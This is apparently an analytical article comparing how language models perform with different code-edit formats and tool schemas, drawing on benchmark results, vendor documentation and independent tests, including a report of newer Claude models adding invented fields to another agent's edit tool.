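Some of these gaps may come from chance or differences in setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 45.3% of the polyglot exercises in December 2024 and 51.6% in January 2025, with the same model version and format. On the Python exercises, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored 71.4% with search-and-replace through one hosting company and 65.4% through another, and its well-formed rate fell from 94.7% to 84.2%. The gaps for Llama and GPT-4 Turbo are therefore too small to conclude much from. The leaderboard also has a second whole-file row for o1-mini, with a score of 27.1% instead of 70.7%, which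 may be a mistake.

Aider's benchmarks also include a few results for architect mode, in which one model plans the change and another writes the edits. QwQ-32B solved 20.9% of the polyglot exercises alone and 26.2% with Qwen2.5-Coder as its editor. DeepSeek R1's score rose from 56.9% to 64.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its editor; Sonnet scored 51.6% alone. But o3's score at high effort fell from 81.3% to 78.2% when GPT-4.1 wrote the edits.

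All three pairs have a well-formed rate of 100%, but that figure probably excludes the editor's mistakes. Qwen2.5-Coder broke the search-and-replace format in 28.4% of exercises when it worked alone, so it probably made some errors as an editor too.

### Does apply_patch training explain GPT-5's errors?

GPT-5 solved more exercises than any other model on the leaderboard, but made more format errors than most of the models with the closest scores. The errors may occur because OpenAI trains its models to edit with apply_patch, whereas Aider has GPT-5 write search-and-replace blocks. GPT-5 would then find the right change but sometimes make mistakes when writing it in a less familiar format.

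GPT-5 at high effort had 14 more exercises with a malformed response than o3-pro. This gap is probably real, since it is about three standard errors if the two runs count as independent samples. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is less fair because Aider had adjusted Gemini's format to suit how the model tends to format edits.

OpenAI's other models make the explanation less convincing. All of these runs used search-and-replace:

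| Model | Date of run | Solved | Well-formed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | December 2024 | 61.7% | 91.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | February 2025 | 27.1% | 93.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o, newer version | March 2025 | 45.3% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 52.4% | 98.2% |
| o4-mini, high effort | April 2025 | 72.0% | 90.7% |
| o3-pro, high effort | June 2025 | 84.9% | 97.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | August 2025 | 41.8% | 79.1% |
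| GPT-5, high effort | August 2025 | 88.0% | 91.6% |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest counterexample, since OpenAI trained it on apply_patch's diff format but it broke Aider's format in only 4 of 225 exercises. Training on one format evidently doesn't stop a model from using another that the prompt explains well. OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1 also recommends Aider's format, so the model may have been trained on both.

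The o1 run took place four months before OpenAI published the apply_patch format with GPT-4.1, and it had malformed responses in 19 exercises, the same number as GPT-5. OpenAI could have used the format internally before then, but o1's errors also show that a well-formed response rate near 91% needs no special explanation.

Well-formed rates can also change sharply between versions of a model. In the six weeks between the two ChatGPT-4o runs, the model's score rose by 18 points, while the number of exercises with a malformed response rose from 15 to 80. Gemini 2.5 Pro's well-formed rate rose from 92.4% in the March 2025 version to at least 99.6% in the June version, in the same format. Training probably caused these changes, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether that training was related to edit tools.

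Whatever caused the errors, they had little effect on GPT-5's score. At high effort it failed 27 exercises, and malformed responses caused at most 19 of those failures. The real number is probably much lower, because GPT-5 had a chance to correct each malformed response.

The malformed responses would be better evidence than the counts. If GPT-5 was falling back on apply_patch, some of them should contain lines such as `*** Begin Patch` or a stray `@@`. Users can also test this directly, because Aider added a "patch" format for GPT-4.1 in version 0.82.0 and its `--edit-format` switch lets them choose any format for any model. If the format mismatch causes the errors, GPT-5 should make fewer of them with "patch" than with search-and-replace, while models from other developers should show no such improvement. The leaderboard has no results for the "patch" format.

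## What OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to use, and what they advise developers

Aider's leaderboard has no information about GPT-5's training, so it can't show whether that training caused the model's malformed edits. In their documentation, OpenAI and Anthropic both name edit tools they used in training and advise developers to use the same ones. The companies know first-hand what they trained on, but in giving this advice they also assume that their models edit worse with other tools, which only a comparison can show.

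### OpenAI's guides from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-4.1 extensively on the apply_patch format. It recommended the format mainly to save new developers guesswork, and added that the model handles diffs in any format well if the prompt gives clear instructions and examples. It published no success rates for apply_patch or for the two alternatives it suggested, Aider's format and one that uses tags.

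Independent results only partly support this claim, and "any format" is too broad. GPT-4.1 rarely broke Aider's format, but in the *Diff-XYZ* benchmark it almost always failed at unified diffs without line numbers, even when given a description and an example of the format.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4.1 does better when developers list its tools in the API's dedicated field than when they paste tool descriptions into the prompt and write their own parser for the replies. OpenAI had emphasized the dedicated field more in training GPT-4.1 than in training earlier models. Using the field raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 2%. If that means two percentage points, the gain is 10 of the 500 issues, which could be chance if OpenAI ran each version only once.

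OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (August 2025) reports "significant gains" from following its advice and adopting "canonical tools whenever possible". It doesn't report the two effects separately, so it's unclear how much the tools contributed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (November 2025) describes a model post-trained on specific tools that are common in coding. OpenAI had also begun to offer apply_patch as a built-in tool, which a developer only has to name in the request because the API supplies the description. OpenAI advised anyone with a coding agent to switch to the built-in version, and reported that it had reduced apply_patch failures by 35% in testing.

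### What the 35% figure measures

OpenAI doesn't say how often patches failed before the 35% reduction. The failure rate could have fallen from 20% to 13%, or from 1% to 0.65%. For an agent that writes 50 patches per session, the first would prevent three or four failures per session, and the second about one every six sessions.

OpenAI also doesn't define a failure. If it counted only patches that returned an error, it missed lossy edits.

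The comparison is between two ways of sending apply_patch edits, so the figure doesn't show that GPT-5.1 edits better with apply_patch than with search-and-replace. OpenAI says the built-in tool uses a free-text call instead of JSON, and the tool's description may have changed too. The improvement may not come from training, since avoiding JSON also helped most models in Aider's 2024 test, where they returned whole files.

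### Advice for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's firmest advice is in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, the page that also contains the V4A grammar. It calls updating the tools a major way to improve performance, and recommends larger changes for developers whose prompts and tools suit another company's model. Its advice depends on how close a tool is to those used in training:

| Tool | What OpenAI says about training | What it advises |
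|---|---|---|
| apply_patch | It trained the model to excel at this diff format | Use OpenAI's exact implementation |
| Terminal | It trained the model mainly with a dedicated terminal tool | Use OpenAI's shell tool, and send each command as one string instead of a list |
| Tools that wrap a terminal command, such as `git` | The model knows the underlying commands | Keep the name, arguments and output close to the original command |
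| Semantic search and other custom tools | It hasn't necessarily trained the model on these | Expect more tuning and experimentation |

OpenAI also suggests shortening long tool results to 10,000 tokens by cutting out the middle, to match the model's training.

For a custom search tool, however, OpenAI suggests making the results look different from those of ripgrep, a common search program, so that the model doesn't fall back on "old habits". The two pieces of advice are compatible, because familiar names and outputs help when a new tool works like the old one but can mislead the model when the tool works differently. An edit tool that closely resembles the one from training but expects different fields may mislead the model in the same way.

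Instructions can override some of these habits. OpenAI gave the model a separate `git` tool, told it to use only that tool for git, and reports that the model completely stopped running git commands in the terminal. But choosing the right tool is easier than filling in an unfamiliar schema correctly on every call.

In its Codex prompt, OpenAI tells the model to try apply_patch for single-file edits, but allows other methods if that doesn't work well. It recommends a script for replacing a string across a codebase.

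OpenAI's wording became much stricter between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Later models may depend more on their own format, but the stricter wording may have more to do with the type of model, since GPT-4.1 is a general-purpose model and OpenAI optimized GPT-5.3-Codex for Codex and similar harnesses.

### Guidance for GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists apply_patch among the ten tools the model supports through the Responses API, which shows only that the tool is available. In the current apply_patch documentation, whose examples use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI comes closer to describing training when it tells developers not to supply a schema, because the model already knows how to construct the operations.

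OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives advice on testing, writing style and delegating work to other agents, but none on edit formats. The guide doesn't give a reason. OpenAI may consider the advice unnecessary now that the edit tool is built in, or GPT-6 may be less sensitive to the choice of format.

### Anthropic's text editor tool

Anthropic's documented edit tool uses search-and-replace, as in the `str_replace` call for `cart.py`. The developer puts a dated version of the tool in the request and can't change its schema, which Anthropic describes as "built into Claude's model". There have been four versions:

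| Version | Announced | Intended for | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `text_editor_20241022` | October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First release |
| `text_editor_20250124` | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same capabilities, "optimized" for this model |
| `text_editor_20250429` | April 2025 | Claude 4 | New tool name, no `undo_edit` command |
| `text_editor_20250728` | July 2025 | Claude 4 and later | Fixes, and an optional limit on how much of a file to show |

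With the April 2025 version, Anthropic changed the tool's name from `str_replace_editor` to `str_replace_based_edit_tool`.

In spring 2025, Anthropic told developers to match the tool version to the model, even though the two versions then available had identical capabilities. Anthropic didn't explain what it had optimized. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been trained more on its own version, or the versions may have come with different descriptions.

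By October 2025, Anthropic was warning that older versions of its tools might not work with newer models. The warning is partly about ordinary software compatibility, which is Anthropic's stated reason for putting dates in its tool types. For example, a harness written for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may offer an undo command that the Claude 4 version of the tool doesn't have. The warning therefore doesn't show that a newer model edits less accurately with an older schema.

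The current text editor page no longer has that warning but still tells developers to match the version to the model. Anthropic's *Tool reference* calls the text editor "model-keyed", meaning the model determines which version to use. With web search, by contrast, developers choose a version for its features.

Anthropic enforces the match between model and tool version for at least one other tool, computer use, which lets a model operate a desktop. According to the company's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 support only the newest version of that tool. A request with the previous version returns an error everywhere except on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

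Anthropic has not released a new version of its text editor tool since July 2025, and its examples now use that version with Claude Opus 5.5. So if newer Claude models handle edit tools differently from older ones, a new version of the documented tool can't be the reason.

### A field with two names

The documentation itself can cause a mismatch. In October 2025, Anthropic documented the `insert` command, which adds text after a given line, with the new text in a field called `new_str`. The current page calls the same field `insert_text`:

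```json
{
  "command": "insert",
  "path": "cart.py",
  "insert_line": 0,
  "insert_text": "# Cart totals\n"
}
```

Both pages describe `text_editor_20250728`, and the change log doesn't list a new field name. Either Anthropic changed the tool without releasing a new version, or the older page was wrong. Several examples on the older page also had the tool's previous name, so a documentation error is plausible.

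A harness built from the older page might accept only `new_str` and reject a call in which Claude correctly used `insert_text`. A developer should therefore check which schema the model was given before concluding that it invented a field.

"Built into the model" also may not mean that Claude relies on memory alone. When a request includes the text editor, Anthropic charges for 745 or 974 extra input tokens, depending on the model. Those tokens are probably a description that the API adds to the prompt. If so, Claude can read the field names there, in addition to having practiced them in training.

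### Training on exact tool signatures

Anthropic's *How tool use works* contains the most direct statement from either company. It says Anthropic optimized Claude on thousands of successful attempts that used the exact signatures of Anthropic's own tools, including the text editor and a terminal tool. It also says, without giving figures, that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, and recovers from errors better.

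The claim about errors is plausible because training with a tool can include its error messages. A model that often received "Found 3 matches" in training may have learned to respond by quoting more context. A custom tool that returns only "edit failed" gives the model a less informative and less familiar message.

Anthropic's claim is about the tool schema, whereas OpenAI's statements about GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex are mainly about the diff format. If Anthropic is right, Claude could make more mistakes with another search-and-replace tool just because its fields are named or nested differently. Pi's tool, for example, takes a list of `oldText` and `newText` pairs. The Qwen Team reports that models often overfit to a single tool-call template, which makes this more likely.

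Claude was probably trained on more than one edit schema, since the edit tool in Claude Code uses different field names from Anthropic's documented edit tool. Anthropic doesn't say how much it trained Claude on each schema.

According to the same page, the vast majority of tool calls go to tools that developers define, so Claude must handle unfamiliar schemas well enough for many purposes. But a typical custom tool might look up a customer's order, which has no close equivalent among Anthropic's own tools. Claude's success with such a tool is weak evidence of how well it would use an edit tool that closely resembles a familiar one.

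### What the companies stand to gain

Both companies benefit when developers adopt their tools, because a product that depends on OpenAI's built-in apply_patch tool or Anthropic's text editor takes extra work to move to another company's model.

But the advice isn't purely self-serving. Both companies publish sample appliers that developers can adapt for other models, and OpenAI also recommended Aider's format for GPT-4.1. Anthropic also admits a weakness when it says Claude is less reliable with equivalent custom tools. These are reasons to take the statements about training seriously, though they don't show how large the effect of training is.

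Some harness developers already follow the advice. OpenHands, for example, offers an optional GPT-5 preset that replaces its standard file editor with apply_patch.

Aider's `--edit-format` switch lets developers compare formats with the same model. To test Anthropic's claim about exact signatures, they would have to change only the field names and keep the format, the description and the applier the same.

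## Models tested on formats they were not trained on

If OpenAI and Anthropic are right about their own models, a model should fail at more edits when a harness gives it another company's edit tool. In February 2026, the security researcher Can Bölük gave sixteen models the same tasks with three edit tools. Bölük maintains oh-my-pi, an open-source coding agent based on Pi, and changed only its edit tool between runs.

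The "patch" tool took diffs in the style of OpenAI's apply_patch, and the "replace" tool took search-and-replace edits. The third tool used hashline, a format Bölük had just invented.

### How hashline works

When the model reads a file, the harness labels each line with its number and a hash, a short code computed from the line's text. With made-up hashes, part of `cart.py` would look like this:

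```
2:d1|    total = 0
...
7:4c|def weight(items):
8:d1|    total = 0
9:7b|    for i in items:
```

To fix `weight()`, the model sends the harness an edit that replaces line `8:d1` with `    total = 0.0`. It can also replace a range of lines or insert text after a line. Because the model never quotes old code, it can't misquote it and doesn't have to find a passage that occurs only once.

The hash protects against stale line numbers, which silently damaged almost every file in Althoubi's test. If a colleague adds one line at the top of `cart.py`, line 8 becomes `def weight(items):`. Its hash is `4c`, which doesn't match the `d1` in the edit, so the harness rejects the edit.

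The hashes don't catch every change. Two hexadecimal characters allow only 256 hashes, so about one changed line in 256 would have the same hash as before by chance. Identical lines also share a hash. If the colleague adds six lines at the top, the `total = 0` from `subtotal()` moves to line 8, the hash matches, and the harness changes the wrong function.

### Bugs planted in React

The test files came from React, a JavaScript library for building web interfaces. A program picked a file at random and introduced a small bug, for example by swapping an operator, flipping a true/false value or removing an early return. The model received a plain-English description of the bug and had to fix it using tools to read, edit and write files.

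A program then compared the result with the original file, before and after automatic formatting. A working fix that differed from the original counted as a failure, so Bölük didn't expect any model to reach 100%. Each model attempted 180 tasks three times with each tool.

Bölük reports these results for individual models:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% of patches failed |
| GLM-4.7 | 46.2% of patches failed |
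| Grok Code Fast 1 | Solved 6.7% of tasks with patch and 68.3% with hashline |
| MiniMax | More than doubled its score with hashline |
| Grok 4 Fast | Wrote 61% fewer output tokens, because it stopped retrying failed edits |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Solved 78.3% with hashline, 5.0 points above the next-best tool |

Patch was the worst tool for nearly every model. Hashline matched or beat replace for most of them, and the weakest models gained the most. According to *pi linehash edit*, the page of a separate editing package, hashline beat patch for 14 of the 16 models.

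The jump for Grok Code Fast 1 is far too large to be due to chance. But Bölük designed both the winning format and the test. The tasks also suit hashline, because undoing a small bug usually means changing one or two lines. Hashline would have less of an advantage on a task that required rewriting half a file.

### Hard or unfamiliar?

Bölük blames unfamiliarity for the failed patches, writing that Grok 4 and GLM-4.7 "just don't speak the language". If that is right, OpenAI's models should do much better with patch than other models of similar ability. The text of Bölük's post can't confirm this because it includes no patch scores for OpenAI models. It also doesn't name the two models for which hashline failed to beat patch. If they are OpenAI's, that result would support the training explanation, but they could also be strong models that cope with any format.

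Without those scores, the failures could equally have occurred because the patch format is hard to use. Even a model that knows the format well can misquote old code or put hunks in the wrong order.

Bölük's failure rates combine format errors with misquoted code, so they don't show why Grok 4's patches failed. If Grok 4 often left out `*** End Patch` or wrote git-style headers, that would suggest it didn't know the format. If it mostly misquoted old code, it would probably have made many of the same mistakes with replace.

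The hashline results suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. No model had trained on hashline, whereas most coding agents, including Claude Code, use some form of search-and-replace, so training can only have favored replace. Yet hashline did at least as well for most models, so it must have had some other advantage, most likely that a short label is easier to copy than code. Hashline also isn't completely unfamiliar, because models often see numbered lines in search tool output.

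Training a model on hashline might improve its edits further, so this result doesn't show that training on a format is useless. A model can also learn an easy format from its description but struggle to learn a hard one that way.

The three tools may also have differed in more than their formats, since each needs its own description and applier. In Aider's benchmark, the older GPT-4's score rose from 26% to 59% when Aider changed theprompt and applier along with the format. Bölük cites these scores as GPT-4 Turbo's and attributes the increase to format alone.

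### A smaller test in three languages

The developer nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, tried to reproduce the advantage of hashline over replace. nwyin was building a harness called tau and wanted to know which format to make the default. The test used planted bugs again, with 20 tasks in each of three languages and one attempt per task. Each cell gives the share solved with replace, then with hashline:

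| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% / 70% | 80% / 85% | 95% / 90% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 90% / 85% | 85% / 85% | 85% / 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% / 50% | 75% / 70% | 45% / 55% |

One task is worth five points, so most of these differences are only one or two tasks. Over all 180 attempts, the models solved 143 tasks with replace and 136 with hashline. Python accounts for the whole gap, with 50 tasks solved using replace and 41 using hashline. nwyin suggests that edits by line number may go wrong more often in Python because indentation is part of its syntax.

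The hashline results came from earlier runs, so tau may have changed in between. nwyin also says that Bölük's test gave models feedback from a language server, a program that reports errors such as mismatched types as code is edited. A model could use that feedback to repair a bad edit, but nwyin's models did not get it.

Because nwyin didn't test patch, the replication doesn't check Bölük's most striking result, but it does weaken the case that hashline is better than replace in general.

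nwyin also looked at 20 replace edits that failed. In about eleven, the model quoted code that wasn't in the file at all. In about eight, it copied the harness's line numbers into the quotation, and only one edit failed because of stray whitespace. A whitespace-tolerant applier would therefore have rescued at most one of the 20, although *CODESTRUCT*, with far more data, lists whitespace as a common cause of failed matches.

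### Giving every format the same training

Bölük and nwyin used finished commercial models, so they couldn't control which formats the models had been trained on. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same base model on each format, so their study is the best available test of how hard a format is with most of the effect of unfamiliarity removed.

Unified diffs remained difficult for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B even after it was trained on them. It solved 33.2% of tasks with an applier that used the line numbers in its diffs without checking them. Before this training, it had solved 48.7% by writing complete code.

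Cheng and colleagues then designed two formats based on the syntax tree, which represents a program as nested parts, such as a loop inside a function. To change line 10 of `cart.py`, `total += i.grams`, a model using their block format rewrites the smallest structure around the line, the two-line loop. In their function format, it rewrites all five lines of `weight()`. If a block's old text also occurs elsewhere in the file, the program that prepares the training examples adds neighboring code until the passage is unique.

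The tree is needed only to prepare those examples. The applier finds the old text by searching for it, as with any search-and-replace edit. The scores are averages over the same five sets of Python tasks:

| Format used in training | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (writes complete code) | 35.4% | 48.7% | 53.8% |
| Complete code | 52.2% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
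| Ordinary hunks, located by text | 48.9% | 54.4% | 62.2% |
| Blocks | 50.6% | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| Whole functions | 50.8% | 57.3% | 64.9% |

The ordinary hunks are the closest of these formats to apply_patch, since both locate changes by quoted text and mark lines with plus and minus signs. After training, the models scored only two to three points lower with these hunks than with complete code. In a separate JavaScript test, the gap was almost ten points (56.6% against 66.1%).

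Both gaps are far smaller than the failure rates Bölük found for Grok 4 and GLM-4.7, even though those two models are far more capable than these small ones. Lack of practice therefore probably explains a good part of the trouble Grok 4 and GLM-4.7 have with patch. The comparison is loose, because Cheng and colleagues used short files and a lenient applier, and their format has none of apply_patch's file headers.

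Formats also differ in familiarity after equal training, because the base models had already been trained on enormous amounts of complete code. Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how unnatural it is for such a model to write disconnected fragments. Some of a format's apparent difficulty may therefore be unfamiliarity left over from pretraining.

The researchers are from Nanjing University and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they designed the formats that did best. The formats ranked in much the same order with a second set of training data.

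*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) offers different evidence that practice matters. In its training tasks, a model found the function to be changed and used `str_replace` to write a repair plan there as a comment. When the training tasks instead had the model put the plan in its final message and edit nothing, the trained model's score on SWE-bench collapsed. The model evidently needed practice in changing files, though the experiment doesn't show whether practice with a different edit tool would have worked as well.

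### Trained models in other harnesses

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, moved open models with known training between four harnesses. SWE-Lego and Nebius had trained only on attempts made in OpenHands, and Nex-N1 on attempts in several formats. The table gives the share of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified that each model solved:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
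|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before agent training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Nex-N1, trained from it | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before agent training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

SWE-Lego's result in OpenCode is the clearest sign of a mismatch. OpenCode couldn't parse the model's tool-call format, so most attempts contained no usable action. The model scored lower there than its base model, even though training had nearly doubled its score in OpenHands. The parsing problem affected reading files and running commands as much as editing.

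The other drops are harder to interpret. Nebius's score fell 29 points from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, but it still beat its base model there. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training causes the differences between harnesses, because the base models' scores vary by fewer points. But the original Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score between those two harnesses, more than Nebius's 59%. The trained models' OpenHands scores also come from earlier reports, so differences in setup may have widened the gaps.

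Thangarajah and colleagues think the main cause is that a model learns a different way of planning from each harness. The edit format is only one of many things that changed in these comparisons.

### How much the harness changes the result

Bölük's tasks required very little programming, so the edit tool strongly influenced the score. It may matter less in harder tasks. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with one run per combination.

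| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | MiniMax M2.5: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |

With the same model, the harnesses' pass rates differ by at most eight percentage points, or four tasks. The 95% interval for that gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the study is too small to rule out a larger effect. Researchers at Sentient Labs ran the study on open-source harnesses that other groups had built.

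The 40-fold difference in tokens is probably inflated. Goose's figures work out to about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, although a harness normally resends the instructions and the conversation at every turn. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that the instructions and tool definitions alone took about 800 tokens in the leanest harness they tested. Goose's counter probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap.

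Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs unchanged to measure the effect of chance. On 45 hard issues, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a set of 445 issues, eight of twelve comparisons were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points. Costs differed between harnesses by a factor of three to four for one model and by less than 10% for others.

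They also removed the file-edit tools from Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 had solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard issues with those tools, and its score without them was within one issue of that. It could still edit files with terminal commands, a method it knew because Anthropic also uses it in training. But the result shows that a strong model with a terminal doesn't depend on its usual edit tool.

The larger differences between harnesses seem to have had little to do with editing. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard issues, but less than two points higher on the larger set.

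Tool sets with similar pass rates can also differ in reliability. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six sets of tools with similar capabilities, using three models and 11,700 attempts at real software issues. Average solve rates were similar, but adding simple tools for searching, viewing and string replacement to a plain terminal raised the estimated chance that Qwen3-Coder 30B would solve an issue nine times out of nine from 2.0% to 9.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only two to three points on measures of this kind. The tools were added together, so the edit tool's share of the gain is unknown.

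Bölük's results are compatible with these smaller effects. Grok Code Fast 1 had no terminal to fall back on, and its tasks were easy apart from the edit. On a difficult issue, a capable agent can recover from several failed edits by using more tokens, and it may still fail for reasons unrelated to editing.

### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to cross several models with several formats and know what each model had practiced. The simplest version takes two copies of one model and trains them on the same tasks, one with replace and the other with patch. The researcher then tests both copies with both tools. These invented scores show how to read the result:

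| | Tested with replace | Tested with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with replace | 80% | 60% |
| Trained with patch | 74% | 70% |

The copy trained with replace does 20 points worse with patch than with replace. The copy trained with patch also does worse with patch, but by only four points. The average of these gaps, 12 points, is how much harder patch is. Practice accounts for the other eight points, which widen the gap for the first copy and narrow it for the second.

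Someone who tested only the first copy would see the 20-point drop but couldn't tell how much of it came from each cause. Bölük's figures for Grok 4 and GLM-4.7 have the same problem.

Hashline would make a useful third tool, since neither copy would have been trained on it. The researcher would also have to describe every tool with equal care, apply the same rules for ambiguous matches, and count malformed edits, failed matches and lossy edits separately. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time, while one with 45 tasks would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time.

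An easier version would use commercial models whose developers have named their preferred tools. If practice with a format matters, Claude models' scores should fall more than those of GPT models of similar ability when both switch from replace to patch. Bölük published the per-run reports along with the code for oh-my-pi, so anyone can make this comparison for the models in that test.

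## Why newer Claude models added invented fields to another agent's edit tool

Bölük's three tools used different edit formats, but a much smaller difference may also cause errors. Pi, the open-source agent that oh-my-pi is based on, edits files by search-and-replace, and so does Claude Code. Their edit tools differ mainly in how the fields are named and nested. In July 2026, Armin Ronacher, a programmer who works on Pi, reported in *Better Models* that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes called Pi's edit tool with fields that aren't in its schema, and that older Claude models did not.

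In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) describes building Pi to work with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and several other providers. Zechner defined Pi's tool calls with TypeBox, a library for writing schemas that programs can use to check data.

### A correct edit in a rejected call

Pi's edit tool takes a path and a list named `edits`, so the model can make several replacements in one call. This is a valid call for the `cart.py` task:

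```json
{
  "path": "cart.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "def weight(items):\n    total = 0",
      "newText": "def weight(items):\n    total = 0.0"
    }
  ]
}
```

In a rejected call, another field follows the new text:

```json
{
  "path": "cart.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "def weight(items):\n    total = 0",
      "newText": "def weight(items):\n    total = 0.0",
      "requireUnique": true
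    }
  ]
}
```

In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte. But Pi's schema allows only those two fields in each entry, so Pi rejected the whole call and prompted the model to retry. The model then had to write the entire replacement again.

The extra field would not have helped Pi. Its edit tool already requires the old text to identify a single place in the file, according to *Pi Coding Agent*, an analysis of Pi's source code.

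The invented names changed from call to call. Ronacher lists 16 of them, grouped here by what they seem to mean:

| Apparent meaning | Invented fields |
|---|---|
| How to match the old text | `unique`, `requireUnique`, `matchCase`, `forceMatchCount` |
| A second replacement | `oldText2`, `newText2`, `oldText_2`, `newText_2` |
| A label or location | `type`, `id`, `kind`, `in_file` |
| Unclear | `children`, `notes`, `cost`, `event.0.additionalProperties` |

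In one example, the model added fields for a second replacement, `oldText2` and `newText2`, but left both empty. The last name in the table includes `additionalProperties`, the JSON schema setting that allows or forbids unlisted fields.

### How often the calls failed

Ronacher never got the failure from a fresh prompt like "edit this file". It occurred in some longer sessions, where the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines. Ronacher could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis.

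| Test with Opus 4.8 | Failures |
|---|---|
| Fresh prompt | None |
| Continuing Baudis's session | About 20% |
| The same, with earlier thinking removed | About 10% |
| Strict schema enforcement turned on | None |

"Thinking" is the reasoning that the model wrote before its earlier replies and tool calls. In strict mode, Anthropic apparently uses constrained decoding.

The 20% rate comes from a session Ronacher chose because the failure occurred there, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Ronacher also doesn't report how many times he ran each test. If he continued the session 50 times with thinking and 50 times without, the rates in the table would mean 10 failures against 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He would need about 200 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10%.

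The comparison with older models has the same weakness. An older model that failed 5% of the time would still have a 36% chance of showing no failures in 20 runs. The result for strict mode is easier to trust, because a server that blocks unlisted fields should prevent this error.

### What Claude Code accepts

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source code, but Ronacher examined the minified program, a compressed version that is hard but not impossible to read. Its edit tool has no list and puts all its fields at the top level:

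```json
{
  "file_path": "cart.py",
  "old_string": "def weight(items):\n    total = 0",
  "new_string": "def weight(items):\n    total = 0.0",
  "replace_all": false
}
```

The last field is optional, and tells the tool to change every occurrence of the old text instead of requiring a unique match.

Claude Code also tolerates many mistakes in its tool calls:

| Mistake in the call | What Claude Code does |
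|---|---|
| A field that isn't in the schema | Removes it without reporting an error |
| A related name, such as `old_str` or `path` | Accepts it as `old_string` or `file_path` |
| A value of the wrong type | Converts it |
| A broken code for a Unicode character | Repairs it |
| Tool-call markup in the visible reply | Detects it and has the model try again |

If a model sent `requireUnique` to Claude Code, the program would delete the field, make the edit and report success. Neither the model nor the user would see an error.

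Ronacher suspects that Claude Code accepts `old_str` because Anthropic trained earlier models on its documented text editor, which uses that name. Claude Code doesn't turn on strict mode, and Ronacher guesses this is because its tool definitions would exceed Anthropic's complexity limits for that mode.

### How training could produce the extra field

Ronacher's main hypothesis is that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code, or in a harness much like it, and that this training left them with habits that Pi doesn't tolerate. Some of the steps in this explanation are visible in Claude Code's program, but the steps about training are not:

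| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's edit tool is flat and has one optional field | Observed in the program |
| Claude Code drops unknown fields and repairs other mistakes | Observed in the program |
| Anthropic trains newer models in Claude Code or a close copy | Inferred |
| The training harness forgives the same mistakes | Inferred |
| Calls with stray fields therefore earn full reward | Follows if the two inferences above are right |
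| The model learns to expect an optional field, and makes up a name for it in Pi | Inferred from the rejected calls |

Training could reward a stray field if the harness removes it and the attempt still succeeds. Suppose a model attempts a task four times and earns 1 point for each attempt that passes the tests. Two attempts pass, one with only clean tool calls and one with a stray field that the harness removed. A common training method compares each attempt's score with the group's average, here 0.5, so both successful attempts score 0.5 points above average. Training then makes the steps in both more probable, including the stray field.

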